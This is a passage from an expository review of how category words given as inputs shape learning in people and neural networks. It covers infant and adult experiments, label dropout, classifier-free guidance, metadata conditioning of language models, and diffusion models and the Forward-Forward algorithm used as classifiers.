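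The researchers built two versions of the model with a fast and a slow network. In the first, the inputs and outputs of both networks included five units for the word, ten for the toy's appearance and eight for how it felt. In the second, the word was only an output of the slow network. They simulated 40 infants with each version and presented each toy to each infant about 2,000 times. One toy always came with its word and the other never did. For the test, they set the word inputs to zero, ignored the word outputs and switched off touch, because the real infants had seen only pictures. They then recorded how badly the fast network reproduced each toy.

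Only the version with input words behaved like the infants. Its estimated error at the start of the test was 1.43 for the named toy and 1.20 for the other, and the gap closed over eight presentations. The version with output words showed no overall difference between the toys.

The difference arises in the hidden layer. When the word is an input, this layer computes roughly h = g(Ax + Bw + b), where B contains the weights on the word. During training, Bw contributed to the hidden representation of the named toy, and the output weights adapted to the result. Setting w to zero removes that contribution, so h changes and the reconstruction gets worse. For the unnamed toy, w was already zero during training, so nothing changes. When the word is an output, there is no Bw term, so testing without the word leaves h unchanged for both toys.

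The error is the difference between a toy's features and the network's reconstruction of them. Capelier-Mourguy and colleagues use it as a stand-in for looking time, assuming that infants look longer at what doesn't match their expectations. The model has no step that assigns a toy to a category. A network could reconstruct the castanet badly even if its hidden representations of the castanet and the wooden balls were easy to tell apart.

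In their second simulation, the network with input words learned two categories, one named and one not, from four examples each. It then received a fifth example of each without words. The error was again higher for the named category, at about 1.35 compared with 1.00 at the start, even though the word had brought that category's members closer together in the hidden layer than those of the unnamed category.

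This prediction is the opposite of the one from the rabbit simulation, where a known name made new examples easier to learn. Capelier-Mourguy and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to the material, since their two categories were small and distinct, while the earlier 26 overlapped and had names only half of the time. But the models also differ in where the word enters. The researchers dropped the version with output words after the first simulation, so they never ran the comparison that would separate these explanations.

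The coding of silence may also have enlarged the effect. Five zeros meant "no word", but during training they appeared only with the unnamed toy, so they became a cue for that toy. When the named toy was presented in silence, the network therefore lacked its word and also received a misleading cue. A misleading cue can do more harm than a missing one, as the maximum-margin example showed. Using a separate code for "no word given" would show how much of the error comes from this conflict.

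### A word that comes back by itself

A learner might also supply the missing word from memory, an idea the psychologist Gary Lupyan calls the label feedback hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, seeing a dog activates the word "dog", which in turn strengthens the features that are typical of dogs and distinguish them from other animals. If this is right, the word still influences someone who knows it, even when the test leaves it out. *Some Past and Present Projects*, a summary of Lupyan's research, mentions one drawback of the effect, that calling a chair "chair" makes it harder to remember whether one has seen that particular chair before.

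Lupyan illustrated the hypothesis with a network of 30 units for perception, two for words and 60 hidden units between them. According to Henningsen-Schomers, Garagnani and Pulvermüller (2023), in *Influence of language on perception and concept formation*, the main result was that words made examples of the same category more alike and examples of different categories less alike. They also note that the network learned only two concepts, each from a single prototype, and has little in common with the structure of the brain. The simulation can illustrate the mechanism, but it is weak evidence about new and varied examples because each concept had only one prototype.

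Henningsen-Schomers and colleagues built a much larger model, with 12 areas that correspond to parts of the human cortex. Six areas are for seeing and moving the hands, and six are for hearing and pronouncing words. Its neurons send brief pulses, or spikes, as real neurons do. Each network learned ten concepts from three examples each, and each example activated 12 neurons in a visual area and 12 in a motor area.

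The researchers modelled concrete and abstract concepts differently. The three examples of a concrete concept, such as "hammer", shared six of the 12 neurons in each area. The examples of an abstract concept, such as "democracy", had no neuron common to all three, but each pair shared four. Similarly, a parliament may share a feature with a polling booth, and a polling booth may share another with a show of hands, without all three having any feature in common.

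Half of the networks received the same word pattern with every example of a concept, and the other half received random noise in its place. There were 48 networks, 12 for each combination of concept type and training. The researchers then showed every network the examples without words and measured the distances between the resulting patterns of activity. The table shows how much learning with words changed the average distance.

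| Distance and location in the network | Concrete concepts | Abstract concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Between concepts, areas that receive the input | +58.6% | +143.0% |
| Between concepts, central areas | +147.4% | +319.0% |
| Within a concept, areas that receive the input | −9.9% | −13.5% |
| Within a concept, central areas | −31.0% | −37.4% |

Words helped the networks separate both types of concept, but they helped more with abstract ones. Networks that had learned abstract concepts without words hardly separated them. This low starting point explains part of the gap between the percentages, but with words, the abstract concepts also ended up slightly better separated than the concrete ones in absolute terms. Words probably helped more with abstract concepts because the word is the only thing present with every example of one, so it links neurons that would otherwise rarely be active together.

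Henningsen-Schomers and colleagues acknowledge that raw distances grow when more neurons are active, and learning a word adds active neurons. But that alone would not explain why the distances within a concept fell. A more serious objection is that seeing an example may simply reactivate the neurons for its word. Each concept would then gain a different word pattern, so concepts would move apart even if their meanings had not changed. The researchers reply that the word also causes some neurons that used to respond to one or two examples to respond to all three, which would fit the shorter distances within concepts.

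The features in this simulation remained effective without the word, even though the networks had always received it during training. In the previous section, a word that was always present could displace the other features. An important difference is the learning rule. These networks use Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together and does not work by reducing an error. In the two-cue model, a simple Hebbian rule would change each measurement's weight by the product of that measurement and the outcome, regardless of what the word already predicted. On average, the weights would grow in proportion to μ, the ideal direction. That network would classify 97.7% of animals correctly without their words, even if every training example had included one. Nearly all networks outside neuroscience learn from errors, however, so they don't have this protection.

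The test also used the same 30 examples as the training. It shows that words had a lasting effect on how the networks represented familiar things, but it doesn't show how the networks would have treated new ones, such as a fourth hammer.

### People who learn with and without words

Lupyan's *Labels Facilitate Learning of Novel Categories* is an early report of the best-known human experiment. Students imagined that they were exploring another planet and had to learn which of 16 aliens to approach and which to avoid. The two kinds differed slightly in the shape of the head and body. After each choice, a bell or a buzz indicated whether it was right. For some students, a printed nonsense word, "leebish" or "grecious", then appeared next to the alien.

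The word was redundant, because the bell or buzz had already given the answer. It also came after the choice, so students could not use it as a shortcut, and in that way it was more like a target than an input. The students who saw the words still learned faster.

Lupyan then tested the students for 144 trials without words or feedback, and included aliens they had not seen before. This is the closest human equivalent of giving a network unlabelled inputs. Both groups did well above chance on the new aliens. The students who had learned with words stayed accurate throughout, while the others became less accurate. Only the last 20 participants took this test, so the difference in forgetting is based on very few people.

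The benefit may not have been specific to words. In a further experiment, symbols resembling hieroglyphs helped nearly as much once people had learned which symbol went with which kind of alien. Seeing the alien move up or down toward the place where it "lived" did not help. People who saw the words but failed to learn which went with which aliens did no better than those who saw no words. Many students in the group without words also said they had made up their own names. Researchers can't completely deprive adults of words the way they can with a network.

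Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland published the full study in 2007. In the second experiment, they divided 75 people into four groups, which received printed words, spoken words, the cue about where the aliens lived, or nothing extra. The two groups given words learned faster than the other two.

Kaicher (2025), in *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'*, repeated that experiment online with 76 people and found no difference among the groups in the speed of learning. Kaicher calls the result a partial replication because average accuracy over the whole session did differ among the groups, though not in the same pattern as in the original. The group with spoken words scored about five percentage points higher than the group without words, and the group with printed words scored about four points lower. Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026), in *Are Redundant Labels Helpful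 during Category Learning*, say that an online replication of the same experiment failed to reproduce its key result.

The analysis in Kaicher's report treats each person's nine blocks of trials as separate observations, as if 684 different people had each completed one block. This makes differences between the groups look more certain than they are. It also counts lasting differences between people as noise, which makes a difference in learning speed harder to detect. The participants were also older than the students in the original study and did worse overall. The replication is a good reason to doubt that redundant words reliably help, but it does not show that they never do.

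Words can even slow learning. In 2011 Brojde, Porter and Colunga reported that people learned to sort objects by texture or brightness less well when the categories had names. They suggested that words direct attention to features that have mattered for naming in the past, especially shape. *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* describes a computational model based on a similar idea. An overhypothesis is an expectation about categories in general, for example that things with the same name have the same shape. In the model, a word activates such expectations, which speed up learning if they fit the category and slow it down if they don't. This could explain why words helped with the aliens, which differed in shape, and hindered sorting by texture. The networks described above learn which features go with a particular word, but they start with no experience of which features words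 usually go with.

Children do have such a history, and its effect shows when they and networks learn from the same examples. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* tested 24 children aged five to seven on invented categories that depended on size, shape or pattern. For each category, the children saw six pairs of objects, each pair for six seconds. With some pairs they heard the name ("These are both modis"), and with the rest only "Look at these!" They then had to pick out the modis among 12 new objects. Image networks learned from the same pairs. The table shows the proportion of correct answers when the pairs made the relevant feature easy to isolate.

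| Relevant feature | Children, one named pair | Children, six named pairs | Networks, one named pair | Networks, six named pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Shape | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Pattern | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

The children needed only one named pair to learn shape and pattern, while the networks were near chance on shape with one name. Across all conditions, naming more pairs did not reliably help the children. When the pairs made the relevant feature harder to isolate, extra names also did little to help the networks learn shape, and the children were close to chance on size even with all six pairs named.

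The comparison is somewhat unfair to the children because, on the pairs without names, the networks still received a signal of whether the two objects belonged to the same category, while the children only heard an invitation to look. But the children had years of experience with words, so a single "modi" may have been enough to prompt an expectation about shape, whereas the networks had to learn from the labels which feature mattered.

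### Whether the object or the word comes first

In the alien experiment, the word followed the object. Michael Ramscar and colleagues argued in 2010 that this order is better, and they called the difference the feature-label-order effect. Their argument relies on competition between cues, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. If the object comes first, its features are cues that compete to predict the word, whereas a word that comes first is the only cue and has no competition.

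Suppose dogs have four legs and a long muzzle, and cats have four legs and a flat face. When the object comes first and all associations start at zero, the rule settles on a strength of 2/3 from the long muzzle to "dog", 1/3 from the four legs and −1/3 from the flat face. These add up to 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat. The muzzle counts for twice as much as the legs because the legs also occur when the word is "cat". When the word comes first, "dog" predicts four legs and a long muzzle with a strength of 1 each, so the learner finds out which features dogs have but not which of them distinguishes dogs from cats.

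Ramscar and colleagues found the predicted advantage when people learned names for invented creatures. In 2024 another group published two online experiments that repeated both original tests. When people heard or read a name and chose one of four pictures, the results agreed with the original, although the effect was smaller. When people saw a picture and chose one of four names, the results did not agree with the original. The participants also overused the names of the more common categories.

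The researchers who ran the replication suggest that learning from errors always depends on what a person has learned before, so the theory implies that results will vary with experience. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because unmeasured earlier experience could explain almost any result. The test that failed, choosing a name for a picture, is also the one most like classifying an unlabelled input.

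## Training with the word left out part of the time

Leaving the category word out of some training examples can prepare a network to work without it. In the two-cue model, given unlimited data, leaving the word out of even 1% of the examples was enough for correct decisions. Graph networks hide some of their labels to avoid label leakage. *Label dropout* applies the same idea to any network that takes the word as an input.

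### How label dropout works

The experimenter first chooses a rate, say 10%. Each time an example comes up in training, the program has a 10% chance of replacing its word with a symbol that means "missing". It then calculates the error and adjusts the weights as usual. The same example of a dog may appear with its word in one round and without it in the next, and a single set of weights has to handle both cases. At test, every input without a word gets the missing symbol.

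In a one-hot code, the symbol for a missing word can have its own position. The medium-sized dog is then (0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0, 1, 0, 0) with its word and (0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0, 0, 0, 1) without it. Networks that represent words as vectors use one extra vector for the symbol, trained like the others. *ModelLens* (2026) describes a system that recommends AI models for a given task. During training, the system randomly replaces the vectors that identify particular models and datasets with a shared "unknown" vector, so that it also learns to use names, descriptions and other attributes. A model new to the system gets the "unknown" vector.

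Replacing the missing word with zeros at test is simpler, but if those zeros never appeared in training, they can produce hidden representations that the later layers were not trained on. The network can also learn the wrong meaning for zeros, as it did in the simulation with the castanet and the wooden balls. Zeros work well if training also uses them for missing words and for nothing else.

A symbol that marks the word as missing can also change how a network uses the measurements. The two-cue model has to use the same weights on the measurements with or without the word, so at a dropout rate of 10%, its output for a typical dog without its word is only 0.29. In a network with a hidden layer, the units that respond to the measurements can stay off when the word is present and turn on when the symbol appears. The output for the dog can then reach 0.8, as in a network trained entirely without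 words.

In *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) tested dropout directly, using puzzles similar to Sudoku. Each puzzle was a six-by-six grid in which every row and column had to contain the numbers 1 to 6. Each puzzle also had two to four additional rules from a pool of 49, such as a rule that no number may appear twice on a diagonal. The network received the incomplete grid and a coded description of the additional rules. Like a category word in an autoencoder, the description narrowed down the answer without determining it.

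One network always received the description in training, a second received null symbols in its place on a random half of the examples, and a third never received a description. The table shows how often each network filled in the whole grid correctly when the description was missing during testing.

| Test puzzles | Description always given in training | Description hidden half of the time | Description never given |
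|---|---|---|---|
| New puzzles with familiar sets of rules | 33.3% | 74.7% | 72.8% |
| New combinations of familiar rules | 37.4% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Puzzles with a rule absent from training | 28.0% | 52.4% | 53.2% |

When tested without descriptions, the network trained with dropout did about as well as one that had never had any. With descriptions present, dropout slightly lowered accuracy on new combinations of rules, from 98.3% to 96.5%, but raised accuracy on puzzles with an unfamiliar rule from 34.6% to 58.8%. Gangloff and Hůla suggest that a network that always gets a description never needs to infer the rules from the grid, so it has no other way to find them when the description contains an unfamiliar combination.

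The low scores in the first column may be partly due to a misleading input rather than an inability to infer the rules. In ordinary training, null symbols filled the unused places when a puzzle had fewer than four further rules. A description made up entirely of null symbols would therefore mean "no further rules", which was never true in training.

### Leaving out other inputs

*Modality dropout* removes a whole type of input, such as the sound of a video, from some of the training examples. Label dropout is modality dropout applied to the word. Modality dropout can also counter the imbalance that Wu and colleagues measured in networks with several inputs. Suppose a network receives color and depth video but relies almost entirely on the color. When the color video is removed from an example, the network can reduce its error only by using the depth video.

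Which input to remove depends on the task. Removing the photograph and keeping the category word would only teach a classifier to copy the word. But occasionally hiding the camera image could help a robot that ignores its instruction, because the instruction would then be the best remaining guide to what it should do.

With several inputs, some combinations become very rare. If a network has five inputs and the program drops each one independently 10% of the time, only about one example in 11,000 contains a particular input and none of the others, so the network gets little training on using that input alone. One remedy is to vary the rate. In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), a study of predicting when a car will change lanes, the researchers trained some of their classifiers with added copies of each example that had parts of the input missing, at a rate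 drawn at random between zero and a maximum. They filled the gaps by the same rule in training and at test.

Even so, training did not fully match the test. These classifiers classify each moment separately, so their training could not reproduce signal losses lasting about a second, which occurred only at test. The researchers also used a model of how all the inputs vary together. It can average over the possible values of a missing input, so it was trained only on complete data.

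### Classifier-free guidance

Image generators use label dropout to strengthen the influence of the word. Most of them are diffusion models. In training, the program adds random noise to a picture, and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and, over many steps, removes some of the noise it predicts. The network usually also receives a category word or caption, w. During training, the program replaces w with a blank on typically 10 to 20% of the examples, so one network learns both p(x), the distribution of pictures in general, and p(x | w), the distribution of pictures that fit w.

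At each step, the generator makes one prediction with the word and one with the blank, and then exaggerates the difference between them:

guided prediction = ε(x, ∅) + γ[ε(x, w) − ε(x, ∅)]

Here x is the noisy picture, ε is the predicted noise, ∅ is the blank and γ sets the strength of the guidance. If γ is 0, the word has no effect, and if γ is 1, the result is the ordinary prediction with the word. Larger values push the picture further towards the word. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, apply the same formula to the scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens. In terms of probabilities, it amounts to sampling in proportion to

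p(x) · [p(x | w) / p(x)]^γ

Suppose 10% of the pictures that a generator makes without a word show a dog, and 90% of those it makes with the word "dog" do. With γ = 1.5, the formula raises the 90% to 98.8%. A diffusion model follows the formula only approximately, because it applies the guidance step by step. Guidance also makes the pictures less varied, since it favors those that fit the word best.

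The name comes from an earlier method that used a separate classifier to steer the generator. By Bayes' rule, p(x | w)/p(x) equals p(w | x)/p(w), so the ratio in the formula measures how much more likely the word is given the picture, and label dropout makes a separate classifier unnecessary.

The method requires that the network has seen the blank in training. Otherwise the network would be computing ε(x, ∅) from an unfamiliar input, and the difference between the two predictions would mean little. *GEPARD* (2026), which describes a speech generator, makes the same point. Its training procedure replaces a prefix linked to the speaker with a learned "null prefix" on 15% of examples. Recordings whose speaker is unknown or appears too rarely always get the null prefix. These are about 3% of the data, so nearly 18% of examples in total are trained without a speaker.

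The second prediction can keep part of the prompt. *Metadata-Aware Adaptation of a Generative Foundation Model for Conditional CMR Synthesis* (2026) describes a generator of heart scans whose prompts contain the type of scan and further details. Its guidance compares predictions from the full prompt and from one that lacks only the details, which strengthens the effect of the details but not of the scan type.

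### Web addresses in front of documents

The largest experiments on leaving out a word use language models. In *metadata conditioning*, each training document begins with a tag for its source, topic or quality. The tag makes the text easier to predict, but users rarely supply one, so the model also has to work without it.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's website address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of the text. They calculated the error only on the document, so the model wasn't trained to predict the address. They included addresses for the first 90% of training and removed them for the last 10%, called the *cooldown*, rather than dropping them at random throughout. Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained on 160 billion tokens. They tested it without addresses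 on ten sets of questions, with five worked examples in each prompt.

| Training | Average score on ten tests | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 | 42.7 |
| Addresses throughout | 50.3 | 28.8 |
| Addresses on a random 90% of the data | 56.4 | 43.1 |
| Addresses for the first 90% of training, then cooldown | 56.7 | 44.1 |

A model trained without addresses needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the method needed a third less data. Gao and colleagues trained most of their models only once. To estimate the effect of chance, they repeated the last tenth of ordinary training with three different sets of data, and the average score varied by only about 0.1 points. That is reassuring, but the repeated runs don't measure any variation from the first nine tenths.

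A model trained with the addresses throughout did much worse when tested without them. It scored 28.8 on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, which is close to guessing because most of the questions have four possible answers. On the easier questions in ARC-Easy, its score fell only from 75.1 to 72.4. Some of what the model had learned evidently depended on having a tag present, an effect that a method called inoculation prompting exploits.

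Most of what the model learned with addresses must have carried over, because the cooldown lasted for only 16 billion tokens, and an ordinary model that had seen only that much text scored 48.7 on average. In the two-cue model, by contrast, a word that was always present displaced the measurements completely. A web address is a much weaker shortcut than a category word because it doesn't determine the next token. The model still has to learn grammar and facts to predict the text, and the cooldown mainly has to teach it to apply them without an address.

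A longer cooldown brought little or no benefit. The average was 56.8 with a cooldown of 20% and 56.2 with one of 30%.

Gao and colleagues also replaced each address with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", which stayed the same for all documents from that site. The average was again 56.7, so the tag could provide this benefit just by showing which documents came from the same site, whether or not the address had any meaning. Tags that gave only the ending of the address, such as "org", averaged less, at 56.2.

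Meaningful tags are useful when someone wants to choose a tag at test, because nobody could invent a suitable new one for a model trained only with random strings as tags. With suitable invented addresses, such as www.factquizmaster.com, the average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2. On a set of commonsense questions without worked examples, the model scored 60.9 with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

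Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of the cooldown method. Their cooldown model scored 46.7 on average, the same as an ordinary one. They used different training data and test software, which may explain the disagreement. They did find a benefit from random dropout, using a model that saw full web addresses on 90% of its documents and an empty pair of markers on the other 10%, mixed throughout training. It scored 47.8 without an address when the prompt contained five worked examples, and it needed only 60% of the training to match the ordinary model's final score. With no examples in the prompt, it scored 46.9, barely above the ordinary model's 46.7.

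### Guessing the category from a short text

An experiment with artificial languages suggests why the length of the prompt matters. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated strings of symbols from grammars, which are rules for turning one symbol into several. Each string starts as a single symbol, which turns into two or three others. Each of these turns into two or three more, and so on for five levels. Each grammar used one of two sets of rules at each level, so there were 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars.

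The tags named the choices at one, three or all five levels. Half of the training strings had tags, and the other half had mask symbols in their place. Another model trained only on strings with mask symbols. At test, every model had to complete a string from mask symbols and the string's beginning. The table shows the proportion of completed strings that followed the rules.

| Levels named by the tags | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
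|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Five | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

After five tokens, the model trained with full tags never produced a correct string, although it had trained without tags half of the time. By 25 tokens the gap had closed, and the models with tags for one or three levels had overtaken the model without tags.

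Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two parts. If w is the category of a text and x is the text so far, then

p(next | x) = Σ_w p(next | x, w) · p(w | x)

The first factor is the prediction for a known category, and the second is the probability of each category given the text so far. Suppose there are two grammars, A and B, and the next symbol is always 1 in A and always 0 in B. If the first five symbols make A 90% likely, the correct probability for 1 is 0.9. A model that can't infer the grammar from five symbols gives 1 a probability of 0.5. After 25 symbols, the evidence for A may be so strong that even a model that infers grammars poorly predicts correctly.

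A tag supplies w, so an example with a tag trains only the first factor. The model learns what each category implies but gets less practice at recognising the category. To check this, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the tags from the models' hidden representations. After five tokens, the probes were close to chance on the models trained with tags for three or five levels. With prompts of 50 or 100 tokens, the probes did nearly as well as they did on the model trained without tags.

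Less practice is probably not the whole explanation, since the models still had to infer the grammar in half of their training. When the tags were missing at test, the average error in predicting the next token was also almost the same for all the models, even immediately after short prompts. Five tokens into the string, the error was 0.8867 without tags in training and 0.8866 with full tags. This is puzzling, because a model that is bad at recognising the grammar should predict the next token less well. Higuchi and colleagues argue that better predictions within each category make up for this, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two effects cancelled so exactly throughout the string. Part of the difference in the table may come from the scoring, which counts a whole string as wrong if it contains one mistake.

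Another approach is to train the second factor separately. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, use the same sum with the example of text from Wikipedia or Reddit. A model without tags has to infer the source, whereas a model that receives the source as an input can leave p(w | x) out of its prediction. They therefore added a second error to the training:

L = L_text + 0.1 · L_features

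L_text is the usual error in predicting the next token, given certain features of the passage. L_features is the error in predicting the features of the next passage from the text so far. The features are therefore both an input and a target. If nobody supplies them at test, the model uses its own prediction as the input, so it doesn't need a blank to stand in for them.

### Fine, coarse and meaningless tags

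In the grammar experiment, the most detailed tags did the most harm after short prompts, but detail seems to help in real text with longer prompts. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of tags in 1.5-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The tag was left empty on 10% of the training data and in all the tests.

| Tag in front of the document | Average score on nine tests |
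|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality, two-digit score | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Five learned symbols, the same for every document | 47.1 |

Only the detailed tags and the learned symbols beat ordinary training, and the differences are small. The comparison is not equally reliable for every method, because the researchers ran three models only for the methods that had done better than ordinary training. Combining the full address with the two-digit quality score sped up learning at first, but the final result was no better than with ordinary training.

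The five learned symbols carried no information about the document, yet they gave about 40% of the benefit of a web address. An empty pair of markers gave none. The model paid different amounts of attention to the symbols depending on the quality of the text, so it may have used them to store information it had worked out itself. Some of the benefit of tags may therefore not come from the information in them. The result with random strings was weaker evidence for this, because those strings still showed which documents came from the same site.

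A full web address can also be a shortcut, because its last part often summarises the page, as in "wiki/Metadata", and the model can copy words from it. The researchers think this is why the training error fell faster with full addresses than with other tags. However, the kinds of tags with lower training error did not reliably have better test scores.

They also tried putting the tag after the document and training the model to predict it. The tag is then a target, so nothing is missing from the input when users supply ordinary text. A free-form description of topic and format worked as well after the document as before it, averaging 47.3, while the web address averaged only 46.8. The two-digit quality score did slightly worse than the three-level one, apparently because predicting the exact number took up too much of the model's capacity.

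Developers have begun to use tags in larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an openly available model trained with a line giving each text's type, language, subject and source. At first the model also had to predict this line, but the developers later stopped counting errors on it. *KoCo* (2026) reports that further training with a different kind of tag improved Gao and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter model, while further training on ordinary text made it worse.

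Leaving tags in throughout training sometimes does less harm than it did on ARC-Challenge. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles that were always tagged with their web address, country and continent. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. In one comparison, a model trained with tags had a perplexity of 9.33 on test articles with tags and 10.45 on those without. A model trained without tags had a perplexity of 9.97 on articles without tags.

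The model that had always seen tags was slightly worse without them than the model that had never seen any, but the margins of error overlap. But in a larger set of models, each trained on news from one continent, Mukherjee and colleagues found that training with tags lowered perplexity a little even when the tags were missing at test. Perplexity may also be the wrong measure of the damage. Gao and colleagues' model with the cooldown answered more questions correctly than the ordinary model, although its perplexity was slightly higher, at 13.3 compared with 13.2.

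## Trying every word, and teaching a second network to do without it

Label dropout has to be part of the original training, but two other methods can produce a classifier for unlabelled inputs from a network that already takes a category word as an input. One is to try every candidate word on the input and keep the word that fits best. The other is to use the network as a teacher for a second network that never receives the word.

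### Choosing the word that fits best

Suppose a network models p(x | w), which is how likely a set of measurements is for an animal of a given category. Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of each word:

p(w | x) = p(x | w) · p(w) / Σ_v p(x | v) · p(v)

Here p(w) is the prior, the share of animals that belong to the category, and the sum runs over all candidate words v. Suppose an animal's measurements have a likelihood of 0.02 for cats and 0.005 for dogs, and 30% of animals are cats and 70% are dogs. The score is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 for cat and 0.005 × 0.7 = 0.0035 for dog. Dividing by the total of 0.0095 gives cat a probability of 63%. With equal priors it would be 80%.

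Researchers call this a generative classifier, because a model of p(x | w) could also generate new examples. The usual kind, which computes p(w | x) directly, is a discriminative classifier.

Trying every word fails if the network has only learned to copy the word. Given a dog's measurements, such a network outputs "cat" when we try "cat" and "dog" when we try "dog", so both words seem to fit perfectly. In the two-cue model, the measurements contribute r = v·x to the output. Since u = 1 − m, the squared error is (m − r)² if we try "dog" and (m + r)² if we try "cat". The difference is 4mr, so "dog" has the smaller error whenever r is positive. If 10% of the training examples lacked the word, m is 0.29, and trying both words gives the same decisions as leaving the word out. If the word was always present, the network never learned to use the measurements, so m and r are both zero and the words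 tie.

One remedy is to make the network predict x from w, so that its input doesn't contain the answer. Another is to train the network on both right and wrong pairings of x and w, and have it output whether the word fits. Each word then appears with both answers, so the network can no longer tell the answer from the word alone.

A weighted sum can't learn this second task. Let x be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let w code the words the same way. The word fits when x and w are equal, but no pair of weights gives a high total to both (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) and a low total to the mixed pairs. The network has to combine the two inputs in some other way, such as squaring their sum, since (x + w)² is 4 for both right pairings and 0 for both wrong ones.

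### A label written into the picture

Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm, published in 2022, uses both wrong pairings and squares. Hinton proposed it as an alternative to backpropagation, the standard way to train networks, which sends error signals backward through all the layers. In Forward-Forward, each layer learns from its own activity.

The first step is to write the label into the picture. With ten categories, the program makes one of the first ten pixels white and the other nine black, and the white pixel's position gives the category, as *Mono-Forward* (2025) describes. According to *Graph Neural Networks Go Forward-Forward* (2023), Hinton put the label in a corner of the image that contained no information. A handwritten 7 with the label "7" is a positive example, and the same 7 with the label "3" is a negative one.

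Each layer then computes its *goodness*, which is the sum of the squares of its activities. Training raises the goodness of positive examples and lowers that of negative ones. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) gives the rule for a single layer as

p(positive) = σ(Σ_j y_j² − θ)

where y_j is the activity of unit j, θ is a threshold, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 2, a goodness of 4 gives a probability of 0.88 and a goodness of 0 gives 0.12.

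If the first layer already produces large activities for positive examples, the second layer could take a shortcut by passing them on and learning nothing new. The algorithm therefore rescales the activities before they reach the next layer, so that only their relative sizes carry information.

To classify an unlabelled picture, the program writes each label into it in turn, adds up the goodness of all the layers, and picks the label with the highest total. This takes one pass per category, whereas a network trained by backpropagation needs only one. A faster variant, described in *On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025), trains an ordinary output layer to predict the category in a single pass. *Reshaping the Forward-Forward Algorithm with a Similarity-Based Objective* (2025) reports that this variant is less accurate.

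*Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation* reports that Forward-Forward is about 92% accurate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 81% on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Both datasets have only ten categories. With a thousand, each picture would need a thousand passes.

### Image generators as classifiers

A diffusion model that accepts words is already a model of pictures given words. It can't calculate p(x | w) exactly, but Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, found a usable substitute. They add random noise to the picture and have the network predict that noise once with each candidate word. They repeat this with many samples and amounts of noise, and choose the word with the smallest average error. Apart from a constant, the negative of this error approximates a lower bound on the logarithm of p(x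 | w), so a smaller error means a better fit. If all the words are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

p(w | x) ≈ exp(−E(w)) / Σ_v exp(−E(v))

where E(w) is the average squared error with the word w. The method needs no further training.

The main difficulty is that the errors depend far more on the noise than on the word. Li and colleagues show this with a photograph of a Great Pyrenees and the names of two white dog breeds, "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed". The error for each name varied widely from one noise sample to the next, but the difference between the two errors was much steadier. Li and colleagues therefore use the same noise samples for every word.

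They also dropped unlikely words early. For pictures of pets, they tried every breed 25 times, kept the best five, and tried each of those 225 more times. This took 18 seconds per picture on one graphics card. Pictures from ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, took about 1,000 seconds each.

Used this way, the image generator Stable Diffusion classified 61.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly. A small version of CLIP, a system that matches pictures to text, scored 58.2%, and a larger system of the same type scored 76.8%. These systems learned from different data, so the comparison is rough. Li and colleagues also tested a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet, which scored 79.1%. Discriminative networks trained on the same pictures scored between 70.3% and 81.2%.

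That model did unusually well on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a standard discriminative network gets them wrong. It scored 30.2%, compared with 20.8% for the best of the discriminative networks. It had no advantage on two other collections of unusual pictures. Li and colleagues suggest that its mistakes may simply differ from those of the network used to choose the photographs.

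*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) applied a similar method, developed at the same time, to Google's image generator Imagen. Using the same noise for every word and dropping unlikely words reduced the computation by a factor of up to 1,000, but Clark and Jaini still considered the method too slow for practical use. The most striking result was on pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Imagen classified 84.4% of them by shape, compared with 51.6% for CLIP.

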